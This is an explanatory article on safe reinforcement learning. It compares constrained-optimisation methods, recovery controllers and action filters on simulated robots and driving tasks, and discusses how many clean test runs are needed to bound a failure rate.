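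Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The multiplier adds up all past excesses, which engineers call integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller swings back and forth in the same way. They also point out that the proofs that Lagrangian methods end up within the budget assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. The agent may therefore go through many policies that exceed the budget before the multiplier takes full effect.

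The paper's remedy adds two terms to the penalty on cost, one proportional to the current excess over the budget and one that responds to how fast the cost is rising. In the invented example, a proportional term of 0.05 per unit of excess lowers the peak cost from 34 to 29, and the cost then drops only to 17. It still exceeds the budget for eleven policies. In one of the paper's experiments, with a simulated four-legged robot and a cost limit of 200, the ordinary method oscillated throughout training, and the new terms damped the oscillations and greatly reduced the violations.

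The method still needs careful tuning. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that results depend heavily on how fast the multiplier changes. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the controller with one that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The paper reports less oscillation, but so far only in simulation.

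### Predicting the cost of the next policy

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to avoid the violation in the first place. Before each update, the algorithm predicts what the new policy would cost and considers only policies that it expects to stay within the budget. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, choose the next policy $\pi_{k+1}$ to increase reward as much as possible subject to

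$$J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_c(s,a)\bigr]\le d\qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar D(\pi_{k+1},\pi_k)\le\delta .$$

The cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$ is how much more cost the action $a$ would incur than the old policy's usual behaviour in state $s$. $\bar D$ measures how differently the two policies choose their actions, and $\delta$ limits that difference.

The prediction averages over the states that the old policy visited. If the new policy cuts a corner and ends up in an aisle where the vehicle has never been, the prediction leaves out whatever happens there. This is why CPO limits the size of each step. Achiam and colleagues prove that the error can't exceed a certain amount:

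$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest size, in any state, of the new policy's average cost advantage.

The theorem therefore limits how far the cost can exceed the budget, but the limit can be large. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it is 1,400 times $\epsilon$. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound rules nothing out once $\epsilon$ passes about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that provably never exceeds the budget if the first policy complies, but its steps are too small to be practical. In practice, people use an approximation based on sampled data.

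Stooke and colleagues note that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in the Safety Gym tests. *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark, found that CPO and related methods learned safe behaviour on simple robots. On robots with many joints, however, they traded safety for high reward, and Lagrangian methods were generally the safest.

### Keeping every policy inside

A log-barrier method also puts a price on cost, but sets it by how much of the budget is left. It maximises

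$$J_r(\pi)+\eta\,\log\bigl(d-J_c(\pi)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the remaining budget shrinks to zero. The effect on each update is the same as a price of $\eta$ divided by the remaining budget. With $\eta=2$, the price is 0.2 when 10 units remain, 2 when 1 unit remains, and 20 when a tenth of a unit remains. It is therefore highest just before a violation, when the Lagrangian price may still be zero.

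The policy can still exceed the budget if an update is too large. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) identifies the choice of step size as the main difficulty, because steps must be small enough for safety but large enough for learning to progress. The method also needs a starting policy that is within the budget, which a robot that has not yet learned to stand doesn't have.

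In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) extend the guarantee to a setting where the agent never receives a numerical reward or cost. They have language models in mind, which developers often train on people's judgments about pairs of answers. "Zeroth-order" means that the algorithm tries slightly altered copies of the policy and compares the results, instead of calculating which way to change the policy. The altered copies also act in the world, so they have to satisfy the constraints too.

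In each round, the algorithm estimates how much room is left under each constraint and uses the pessimistic end of the estimate. It then picks a step that can't use up more than half of that room. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy and every altered copy stays within the constraints from start to finish. Their main conditions are:

- The developers know a starting policy that satisfies every constraint with some room to spare.
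- Action probabilities change smoothly with the policy's parameters, within known limits.
- Near the edge, some change to the policy always relaxes all the nearly exhausted constraints at once, at no less than a minimum rate.
- The developers know how people's judgments relate to the underlying reward and cost.
- The algorithm can run two policies with the same random numbers.

The last condition is easy to meet with a language model or a simulator, but not on a real warehouse floor, where nobody can replay the same sensor noise and the same passing workers. The proof also requires a lot of data, and halving the acceptable loss of reward multiplies the leading term in the number of runs by 64. With three constraints, the room the theorem guarantees is at most about a hundred-thousandth of $\eta$.

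The experiments went much better than this worst case. On an artificial problem with six states, three actions and three constraints, none of the barrier method's policies broke a constraint in ten runs of 2,000 updates. About two thirds of the policies from a Lagrangian-type method broke at least one, although that method came closer to the best achievable reward. In a second test, on a language model with only eight adjustable parameters, 43.5% of the Lagrangian-type method's policies exceeded the limit and none of the barrier method's did. The barrier method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the Lagrangian-type method reached 2.94. Chen and colleagues did not test a robot.

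SOOPER has the same aim but relies on its prior policy instead of on small updates.

### Steering towards the edge

Fan and colleagues consider unused budget a waste. Each update in their boundary-seeking policy gradient has two parts. The first increases reward without changing cost, at least for small steps. The second moves the policy's cost towards the budget, from above or below. With a budget of 20, it would lower a cost of 25 and raise a cost of 15.

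The proof that the method's cost converges to the budget assumes that the algorithm knows the exact gradients and the exact cost, but in real learning it has only estimates of both. The proof also allows the policy to exceed the budget before it converges, so it doesn't guarantee that the policy keeps to the budget during training. On one Safety-Gymnasium navigation task, the method earned more reward than two competitors and kept its cost near the limit, while theirs stayed well below it.

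The method could make the vehicle take unnecessary risks if the developers set a generous budget. Suppose the vehicle's fastest route involves only 5 unsafe steps and the budget is 20. Taking more risk wouldn't make the vehicle any faster, but the second part of the update would still push the cost up, because it depends only on the gap between cost and budget.

### Same average, different risk

These methods usually limit the average cost per mission, which can hide very bad missions. Other forms of constraint treat those missions differently, as two invented policies for the warehouse vehicle show. Policy A scrapes a shelf on half of its missions, at a cost of 2 each time. Policy B has no cost on 999 out of 1,000 missions, but on the other it brings down a loaded rack, at a cost of 1,000. Both policies have an average cost of 1 per mission.

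| Constraint | Policy A: frequent scrapes | Policy B: rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost: the average is at most 1 | 1, passes | 1, passes |
| Chance: at most 1% of missions cost anything | 50%, fails | 0.1%, passes |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR): the worst 1% of missions average at most 5 | 2, passes | 100, fails |
| Every step: no step ever costs anything | Fails | Fails |

A chance constraint limits how often something goes wrong but not how badly. CVaR averages over the worst cases, so it accounts for the falling rack. The thresholds matter as much as the type of constraint. For example, policy A would pass if the every-step rule allowed costs of up to 5.

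Policy B is also a problem for the learning algorithm. If the agent measures cost over batches of 100 missions, about nine batches in ten contain no disaster. The measured cost in those batches is zero, so a Lagrangian method lowers its penalty on cost.

Constraints that must hold at every step are closest to what people usually mean by "safe", and they are the hardest to train with. A Lagrangian method needs a separate multiplier for every state, which a neural network has to learn. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such a network makes training oscillate more. Its method adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and takes effect before the multiplier has adjusted. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, point out that no algorithm can guarantee safety at every step during training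 without prior knowledge of how the system moves, so they try only to make falls as rare as possible.

### A test on three simulated robots

Daneshmand and colleagues compared CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with their own method, which relies on a separate recovery controller. The robots were HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in two dimensions; Ant, a four-legged robot that moves in three; and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial quadruped with twelve joints. Each fall had a cost of 1 and ended the episode, so the average cost was the share of episodes that ended in a fall. The limit on average cost was 0.05, or one fall in twenty episodes. They trained each method ten times on each robot.

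| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final cost, CPO | 0.007 | 0.103 | 0.956 |
| Final cost, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.001 | 0.326 | 0.377 |
| Falls in training, PPO without a constraint | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Falls in training, CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| Falls in training, PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |

Both methods kept to the limit on HalfCheetah and exceeded it on the other two robots. On the Go1, CPO ended at 19 times the limit, with the robot falling in almost every episode. During training, the robot fell more than twice as often with CPO as with unconstrained PPO, and it earned about a tenth of the reward. The fall counts are slightly biased against CPO because every method trained for the same number of time steps, so a robot that fell early started more episodes and had more chances to fall.

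The constraint was still useful when CPO missed the limit. On Ant, CPO's final cost was twice the limit, but the robot fell 45 times less often during training than with unconstrained PPO.

Daneshmand and colleagues argue that poor tuning can't explain these failures, because they matched the settings across methods and also normalised observations and rewards to help the two constrained methods. This is not conclusive, because matched settings can suit one algorithm better than another, and Lagrangian methods are sensitive to their settings. CPO's failure may also have a more basic cause. Its guarantee only covers updates for which some nearby policy has a predicted cost within the budget. An untrained quadruped probably falls in most episodes, so there may be no such policy nearby. CPO would then exceed the budget until training had brought the cost down.

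They repeated the test with a different cost, charging 1 for every time step outside a region they drew around the upright pose, with a limit of 5 per episode. On Ant, both methods now kept to the limit, at 4.2 for CPO and 3.5 for PPO-Lagrangian. But CPO fell at least 11,119 times and PPO-Lagrangian at least 8,384 times, far more than when each fall had a cost. So, depending on how developers define cost, a policy can keep to its budget and still fail at what they care about.

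### Warning a driving policy about what comes next

A driving policy might keep its cost down more easily if it had an estimate of how close it was to a violation. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, trained a second network to predict how many time steps remained before the next violation, up to 60 steps ahead. The driving policy received these predictions along with the sensor readings, but was not required to act on them.

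The experiments used recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and the Boston part of nuPlan, with 5,000 scenarios from each for training and 1,000 for testing. The MetaDrive simulator replayed the scenarios with other road users that reacted to the learned driver. Each collision or departure from the road added 2 to the cost. The experiments covered five constrained learning algorithms, each trained with and without the predictions.

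On the Waymo scenarios, the predictions lowered the average cost for four of the five algorithms. PPO-Lagrangian's cost fell from 2.03 to 1.54, and the vehicle reached its destination in 90% of scenarios instead of 81%. On nuPlan, the cost fell for only three of the five. PPO-Lagrangian's cost fell from 1.57 to 1.15, but the vehicle reached its destination in 66% of scenarios instead of 72%. For a Lagrangian method with the damping terms of Stooke and colleagues, the predictions more than doubled the cost, from 2.49 to 5.17.

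The predictions helped most clearly when the experimenters added random noise to the simulated lidar, the laser sensor that detects obstacles. Without the predictions, CPO's cost rose from about 2 to over 10 even at fairly low noise levels, while with them it stayed below 3 at every level tested. Results were mixed when policies were trained on one dataset and tested on the other. CPO policies trained on Waymo scenarios and tested on nuPlan had a cost of 0.86 with the predictions and 2.13 without them, but the predictions raised the cost for some other algorithms.

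Keswani and Bhattacharyya report these costs without a numerical budget, so their results show which policies were less dangerous but not whether any kept to a limit. Their significance tests compare results across the 1,000 test scenarios, so they don't show whether a newly trained policy would do equally well. The costs also varied widely. For PPO-Lagrangian on Waymo without the predictions, the standard deviation was about four times the mean, which suggests that a small share of scenarios accounted for much of the cost, as with policy B.

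They recommend PPO-Lagrangian with the predictions for safety-critical deployment because it consistently reduced cost. On the Waymo scenarios, however, its average cost was still 1.54, almost ten times the 0.16 from replaying the recorded driving.

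## How do recovery controllers and action filters work, and when do they fail?

The budget methods let the learning policy choose every action, so if it does something dangerous, the algorithm can only make a repeat less likely. Developers can get a faster response by adding a second component that overrides the policy. A recovery controller temporarily takes over and steers the system back towards a safe state. An action filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if it looks unsafe.

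### Taking control and handing it back

Suppose that a four-legged robot is learning to trot. A recovery then has four steps:

1. Trigger: the robot's body tilts past a set angle.
2. Takeover: the recovery controller starts to command the motors, and the policy's commands no longer have any effect.
3. Return: the controller brings the body upright.
4. Handback: the policy resumes control.

If the trigger comes too late, even a good recovery controller can't save the robot. If it comes too early, the controller does most of the walking and the policy learns little. Once the policy regains control, it may also repeat whatever caused the takeover.

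*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) has the agent learn when to trigger recovery. It trains two policies together: a forward policy that attempts the task, and a reset policy that brings the robot back to try again. A value function predicts how well the reset policy would do from a given state. If the prediction is poor, the system aborts the attempt before the robot reaches a state it can't get back from. SafeMDP also requires a way back but proves that one exists, whereas this method relies on a learned prediction. In the experiments, the robot needed far fewer manual resets and took fewer actions that led to irreversible states.

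Before the task begins, *Recovery RL* (2020) uses recorded data to train a network that estimates the risk of a constraint violation. A task policy is then optimized only for reward, and a recovery policy takes over when the estimated risk crosses a threshold. With a threshold of 20%, an action with a 30% risk would still go ahead if the network wrongly estimated the risk at 10%. Such errors are most likely in situations that the recorded data doesn't cover.

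*Recovery RL* compares its method with five earlier ones on six simulated tasks, and also tests it on a physical robot that avoids obstacles using camera images. It reports a trade-off between task successes and violations that was 2 to 20 times more efficient in simulation and 3 times more efficient on the robot. These figures are hard to use in a safety case because they can improve through extra successes as well as fewer violations.

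### A trigger region that grows

SafeExplorer, the method of Daneshmand and colleagues, uses a recovery controller that somebody has trained in advance and a trigger region that the designer draws by hand. They call it the safe region, but nobody has shown that the robot can avoid a fall from every state inside it. For the Go1 quadruped, the trigger depends on how far the body is from its normal standing pose:

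$$D(s)=\sqrt{(z-0.3)^2+\text{roll}^2+\text{pitch}^2}.$$

Here $z$ is the height of the body in metres, and roll and pitch are its sideways and forward tilt in radians. The recovery controller takes over whenever $D(s)$ exceeds a limit $d$, which grows steadily from 0.05 to about 0.20 during training. A robot at normal height can therefore tilt by about 3 degrees at the start of training and 11 degrees at the end before the recovery controller takes over.

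Growing the region matters a great deal on some robots. On Ant, the robot fell only 4 times during training with a small fixed region, but it earned about as much reward as it would have by standing still. With a large fixed region, it fell 25,700 times. With the growing region, it fell 866 times and learned to walk. On the Go1, however, a medium fixed region did better than the growing one, with 390 falls instead of 830 and almost the same reward. The main benefit of the growing region on that robot is that developers don't have to find the right fixed size.

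A weakness of the formula for $D(s)$ is that it adds metres to radians. The experiment counts a fall when the Go1's body drops below 0.22 metres, which is only 0.08 metres below its normal height. If the robot sinks without tilting, $D(s)$ is 0.08 at the moment of the fall. About a fifth of the way through training, $d$ passes 0.08, and from then on this kind of fall doesn't activate the recovery controller.

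Daneshmand and colleagues tested a recovery controller on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker. With their first distance formula, 61% of the falls happened in episodes where the trigger never fired. In separate tests, their best controller had caught at least 96% of the falls it was called for. They then rescaled height and tilt so that each would reach 1 roughly when the robot fell, and used a tight trigger. Falls in training dropped to 9,634, about a quarter of the 37,954 with plain PPO, but reward was also 25% lower.

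### Why takeovers distort learning

Suppose the robot leans too far and the policy proposes a step forward, but the recovery controller makes it step back instead, and the robot stays up. PPO makes an action more likely when things go better than expected after it. If the log records the proposed step forward as the action taken, PPO can make stepping forward more likely, even though stepping back kept the robot up.

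*Recovery RL* deliberately records the policy's proposed action in this way. This suits its learning algorithm, which can treat the recovery controller as part of the environment. But PPO assumes that the policy being updated produced the data, so Daneshmand and colleagues expect recording proposals this way to bias its updates.

Importance sampling, a standard correction, records the action the robot actually took and multiplies its influence by a ratio. The ratio is the action's probability density under the learning policy divided by its density under the controller that chose it. Many recovery controllers are deterministic, so they always choose the same action in the same state and have no density to divide by. Daneshmand and colleagues also tried a controller with some randomness, for which the ratio exists, but the variance of the updates was up to 13 orders of magnitude higher than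 with their own method. When they capped the ratio at 10, the policy on Ant earned 40% less reward.

Their method, called masking, leaves the controller's actions out of the policy update. This works because of how the probability of a whole run $\tau$ breaks down:

$$p_\theta(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_{t:\,s_t\in R}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\prod_{t:\,s_t\notin R}\pi_{\text{rec}}(a_t\mid s_t)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

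The first factor is the probability of the starting state. The next two are the probabilities of the actions inside and outside the trigger region $R$, which come from the policy and the recovery controller respectively. The last covers the motion of the robot. Only the policy's factor contains its parameters $\theta$, so the others drop out when one asks how a change in $\theta$ affects the average reward:

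$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{mix}}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[r(\tau)\sum_{t:\,s_t\in R}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Bigr].$$

The total reward $r(\tau)$ still covers the whole run, including the part after a takeover. During training, the reward is zero while the recovery controller is in charge, which discourages the policy from triggering it.

The proof requires that the recovery controller stay fixed during training and that the state alone determine whether the policy or the recovery controller is in control. It shows that this formula is unbiased, but the full algorithm also uses PPO's usual approximations. $J_{\text{mix}}$ is the average reward of the policy together with the recovery controller, not of the policy alone.

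Correcting the bias didn't always reduce falls. When Daneshmand and colleagues added only masking, falls dropped from 2,844 to 972 on the Go1 but rose from about 4,500 to 50,000 on Ant. With masking, the policy no longer learned directly from the steps where the controller was in charge, and Ant had many such steps.

### Copying the recoveries that worked

PPO trains a second network to predict future reward, but its predictions tend to be poor during takeovers, when the recovery controller is in charge. SafeExplorer replaces them with values calculated from how the takeover ended: the discounted value of the state where the policy resumed control, or the final reward if the robot fell. If the robot and the controller are both deterministic, the only error in these values comes from the network's estimate at the handback. Otherwise, the values are noisy estimates.

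The policy also imitates the recovery controller, but only in takeovers that ended with a return to the trigger region. The algorithm adds the following term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{t:\,s_t\notin R}\sigma_t\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t^{\text{rec}}\mid s_t).$$

$N$ is the number of steps under the recovery controller, $a_t^{\text{rec}}$ is the action it took, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the policy should imitate that action. The factor $\sigma_t$ is 1 if the takeover ended in a return and 0 if it ended in a fall. Without $\sigma_t$, the policy would also learn to copy the moves that led to falls.

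On Ant, the complete method had 866 falls and a reward of 2,698. Without the imitation term, it had 35,481 falls and a reward of 174. A version that weighted each takeover by how much it improved the robot's prospects had 11,745 falls. Neither alternative copies all recoveries equally, so these results support imitation in general more strongly than they support copying only successful recoveries.

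### Counting all the falls

Daneshmand and colleagues compared SafeExplorer with plain PPO on the same three robots, again with ten runs each. They also counted the falls during the earlier training of the recovery controllers.

| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in training, plain PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Falls in training, SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| Reduction | 255 times | 43 times | 21 times |
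| Falls while training the recovery controller | 168 | 17,723 | 5,469 |
| Reduction with these falls included, one run | 21.3 times | 2.0 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction if 40 runs share the controller | 200 times | 29 times | 18 times |
| Share of takeovers that ended in a fall | 0.2% | 8.7% | 3.0% |

The larger reductions apply to a developer who already has a recovery controller. A developer who has to train one and uses it for a single run halves the number of falls on Ant, to 18,589. That is about 22 times as many as CPO had without a recovery controller, although CPO's policy earned less than half as much reward.

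Daneshmand and colleagues reply that the earlier falls can happen in a simulator or a controlled rig, where they do little damage. This is a good argument if the resulting controller works on the real robot. But the sim-to-real gap affects recovery controllers too, and they have to work in half-fallen positions that are hard to simulate well.

The exact ratios are uncertain. A repeat of the experiment with the same settings averaged 33 falls instead of 15 on HalfCheetah, and 423 instead of 866 on Ant. All the experiments were simulated, and even the reduced numbers would be high for real hardware. The Go1's training corresponds to about 44 hours of robot time, so 830 falls would be about one every three minutes.

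### When the controller is weak

The recovery controller for Ant failed more often than the others. Daneshmand and colleagues attribute this to its training reward, which penalised large motor commands, so the controller learned to avoid the forceful corrections that a tilting robot needs. They deliberately kept this controller because controllers on real robots will also be imperfect.

To measure how often the controller failed, they took one training run with the complete method and one without imitation, and restarted the controller from every state in which it had taken over. It saved the robot in 91.3% of 16,366 takeovers in the run with the complete method, but in only 70.4% of 35,150 in the run without imitation. The controller was the same in both runs, but the policy in the second got the robot into worse positions. A success rate measured with one policy therefore can't simply be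 reused in a safety case for another.

Experiments on Walker2D show how bad a weak controller can be. Daneshmand and colleagues collected 200 states in which the walker was about to fall and counted how often each of three controllers prevented the fall. They then used each controller in training with the same tight trigger.

| Recovery controller | Falls in training | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|
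| None (plain PPO) | 37,954 | 848 |
| Saves 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| Saves 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| Saves 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

With either of the weaker controllers, the walker fell about three times as often as with none, and it learned almost nothing. Even a controller that saves 72% of walkers that would otherwise fall can make falls more frequent, because the tight trigger also activates it for small wobbles that the policy might have handled, and the controller can then cause a fall itself. The controllers' rewards in their own training did not predict which would work. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring the share of saves before the policy starts training, which takes little effort. Their tests of three controllers don't show what share between 72% and 97% is enough, and the threshold probably differs between robots.

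### Switching the controller off

Daneshmand and colleagues tested whether the learned policies had come to depend on the recovery controller by running them with the controller switched off.

On both HalfCheetah and Ant, the policy got as much reward as before. It didn't fall on HalfCheetah, but 12% of Ant episodes ended in a fall. In a separate test with a slightly larger trigger region, the Ant policy alone got a reward of about 3,100, compared with 300 for a policy trained with plain PPO. The Ant policy had clearly learned to walk through SafeExplorer, even with a weak controller.

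At the end of training, the recovery controller was still in control of the Go1 about 5% of the time. Without it, the policy's reward fell by 11% and 39% of its ten-second episodes ended in a fall. With the controller on, at most 6% of episodes ended in a fall, averaged over all of training. The Walker2D policy depended on its controller even more, and its reward fell from 636 to 260 without it.

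Daneshmand and colleagues do prove a limit on how much reward a policy can lose without its controller:

$$|J-J_{\text{mix}}|\le\frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\beta .$$

$J$ is the average discounted reward of the policy alone, $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step, and $\beta$ is the discounted share of time that the policy alone would spend outside the trigger region. With $r_{\max}=10$ and $\gamma=0.99$, $\beta$ is multiplied by 200,000. On the Go1, $\beta$ was about 0.03, which gives a limit of around 6,400, compared with a measured loss of 585. The theorem limits only lost reward, not the number of falls, so developers still have to run the policy alone and count them.

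### Checking one action at a time

Action filters, often called shields, intervene more briefly than recovery controllers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* (Wang and Althoff) distinguishes three ways of correcting a policy. Action masking, which is unrelated to the masking in SafeExplorer, removes unsafe options before the policy chooses, so the policy can't pick "change lane" if there is a car alongside. Action replacement swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one. Action projection searches for the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed, such as braking slightly harder.

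All three need a test for whether an action is safe. A control barrier function $h$ provides one. It is positive inside the region where the system should stay and zero at the edge. The filter accepts an action $a$ in state $s$ only if

$$\dot h(s,a)\ge-\kappa\,h(s),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\kappa$ is a positive number chosen by the designer. Far from the edge, $h$ may fall quickly. As $h$ approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so the system can't cross the edge as long as an acceptable action exists.

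For the car driving at a wall, a suitable $h$ is the distance left over after an emergency stop, $h=x-v^2/2b$. If the car brakes at a rate $u$, then $\dot h=-v+uv/b$, and the inequality becomes

$$u\ge b\left(1-\frac{\kappa h}{v}\right).$$

Suppose that full braking is 6 m/s², the speed is 10 m/s and $\kappa$ is 1 per second. At 20 metres from the wall, the right-hand side is −1, so the car may accelerate at up to 1 m/s². At 12 metres, it has to brake at 3.8 m/s² or more, and at 8.3 metres it has to brake fully. If the policy proposes no braking at 12 metres, a filter that uses projection brakes at 3.8 m/s².

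The filter is quick to compute because it only checks one inequality. It is harder to find an $h$ for which some available action always satisfies that inequality. The formula for the wall works because it includes braking strength. If the designer had used the bare distance, $h=x$, $\dot h$ would be $-v$ regardless of braking, so the filter could not distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. The filter also fails if the brakes are weaker than assumed, as the estimated safe region did on ice.

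### Keeping an escape plan ready

A predictive filter looks further ahead. It uses a model to check whether the system could still escape after the proposed action:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter searches for a plan that starts with this action, avoids every violation and ends in a state where the system can remain safe, such as a standstill on the hard shoulder.
3. If it finds one, the system carries out the action, and the filter stores the rest of the plan.
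4. If it doesn't, the system follows the plan stored at the previous step.

The system always has a fallback plan if it started with one and the model is correct. SOOPER uses the same reasoning when it checks that its cautious prior policy could take over after the next action, but it checks expected cost instead of individual violations.

A plan that avoids collisions for two seconds is useless if it leaves the car travelling at full speed two metres from a lorry. Wang and Althoff therefore require plans to end in an invariably safe set, which is a safe region that moves with the traffic.

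The filter has to allow for everything that other road users might do. It uses reachability analysis, which computes all the positions another vehicle could occupy at each future moment. Suppose a car is 30 metres ahead, travelling at 20 m/s, and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After one second, it will be between 46 and 51.5 metres from where the learned driver is now. After three seconds, it will be between 55 and 103.5 metres from that point. The learned driver's escape plan has to avoid all of these positions. If the policy's intended trajectory is unsafe, the filter changes it to the closest safe one.

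The range of positions that other road users could reach grows quickly with time, and a filter that allowed for every physically possible movement would soon leave the car nowhere to drive. Wang and Althoff limit this range by assuming that other road users obey the traffic rules, so the guarantee does not cover encounters with a driver who runs a red light. They also use a simplified model of the vehicle, which must include everything the real vehicle can do, and they say that developers should check this against recordings from the real vehicle. They report that the filter did not impair the learned driver's performance in simulations based on recorded highway traffic. They also found reachability analysis more suitable than control barrier functions for planning further ahead.

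Many other filters rest on less reliable assumptions. Wang and Althoff reviewed earlier methods for learned driving and found that several predict only the most likely behaviour of other vehicles, or assume that those vehicles keep their current speed. One method for intersections assumed that braking is always safe, which is not true for a car that stops in the path of crossing traffic.

### Rules for following another car

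Filters with simple rules are easier to inspect. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) trained a policy to drive two seconds behind another car in a single lane. Their filters, called safety cages, use fixed rules to set a minimum level of braking. One cage uses the time headway, the distance to the car ahead divided by the follower's speed. The other uses the time to collision, the same distance divided by the difference between the two cars' speeds.

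| Minimum braking | Time headway | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Over 1.6 s | Over 2.5 s |
| Rises to half | 1.6 s down to 1.0 s | 2.5 s down to 1.5 s |
| Rises from half to full | 1.0 s down to 0.5 s | 1.5 s down to 1.0 s |
| Full | 0.5 s or less | 1.0 s or less |

The car applies the largest of three braking levels, one from each cage and one chosen by the policy. For example, suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s is 24 metres behind another travelling at 20 m/s. The headway is 0.8 seconds, which requires 70% braking, and the time to collision is 2.4 seconds, which requires only 5%. The car therefore brakes at 70% or more. The two cages complement each other, because two cars driving very close together at the same speed have a dangerously short headway but no finite time to collision.

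These rules don't guarantee that the car will stop in time, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed and depends on the road. Kuutti and colleagues trained on roads with friction as low as 0.4 and with cars ahead travelling at between 17 and 40 m/s. On the most slippery of these roads, a car travelling at 40 m/s behind one travelling at 17 m/s needs a gap of about 67 metres to avoid a collision, even with full braking. The cages first act at 64 metres, where they require only a fifth of full braking. Wang and Althoff also classify an earlier filter based on a constant distance and headway as having no guarantee.

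A filter also affects what the policy learns. If the cage always brakes in time, a policy that never brakes has no accidents, so training doesn't teach it to brake. Kuutti and colleagues therefore penalise the policy whenever it breaches a cage. They report that the cages eliminated the collisions that normally happen in training, and that the policies drove more safely afterwards with the cages off. A small network that couldn't learn to drive by reinforcement learning alone learned to drive without collisions when trained with the cages.

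The correction that SafeExplorer uses would not apply to such a filter. The proof holds only if the state alone determines which controller is in control, but here the policy's choice of braking also matters. The scenario also contained only two vehicles, so it could not show whether sudden braking by the cage would cause a collision from behind.

### What a developer has to release together

If a policy learned alongside a recovery controller or a filter, the training record describes the two working together. A developer who ships only the Go1's policy is shipping the system that fell in 39% of episodes. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore treat the recovery controller as a permanent part of the robot. Kuutti and colleagues tested their policies without the cages, which is the right test for a car that will be sold without them, but a car sold with cages would need separate tests.

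Changing the policy can also change the controller's success rate, as the two rates on Ant show. If developers retrain the policy to walk faster, it may hand over the robot in positions from which the old controller can't recover. They would have to measure the controller's success rate again, even though they hadn't changed the controller.

The trigger is also part of the released system. At the end of HalfCheetah's training, the trigger region included every state short of a fall, so a developer who installed the controller with those settings would get no protection from it. A tighter trigger is not always safer, however. With the weakest Walker2D controller, training under the first distance formula, which rarely fired the trigger, led to between 41,000 and 55,000 falls. The corrected formula with a tight trigger called the same controller far more often, and falls rose to about 116,000.

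## What does a low number of violations prove about the final policy?

Suppose the developers of the warehouse vehicle freeze its policy, leave its recovery controller switched on, and run 1,000 delivery missions without a collision. The true collision rate is probably not zero. A vehicle that hits something on one mission in 5,000 would pass this test about four times out of five. The developers therefore need to know how high the rate could be despite the clean record.

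### The rule of three

If every mission carries the same chance $p$ of a collision and the missions are independent, the chance of $n$ clean missions in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To have 95% confidence, the developers rule out every value of $p$ that would make their clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value that remains solves

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

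After 1,000 missions without a collision, the collision rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the upper limit is about 4.6 in 1,000.

The 95% describes how reliable the test is. A vehicle with a collision rate above $3/n$ would fail the test at least 95 times in 100. The probability that this particular vehicle's rate is at most $3/n$ also depends on what the developers knew about it beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

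In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues apply the rule to cars. To show that a function fails at most once in 20,000 hours, a developer needs about 60,000 hours of driving without an error. They add that the test hours must have the same mix of conditions that customers will meet, so a dataset with too much motorway driving can't support a claim about city junctions.

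The missions can just as easily fail to be independent. If the developers run all 1,000 missions in one week, they test only that week's weather. If rain makes the loading bay slippery one week in ten, the test has a nine in ten chance of missing the problem, however many missions it includes.

### How far would a car have to drive?

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. In a 2016 report for RAND, a US research organisation, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least this safe. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their answer as 275 million miles without a failure, which is what the rule of three gives if each mile is a trial (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and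 a half years to cover that distance.

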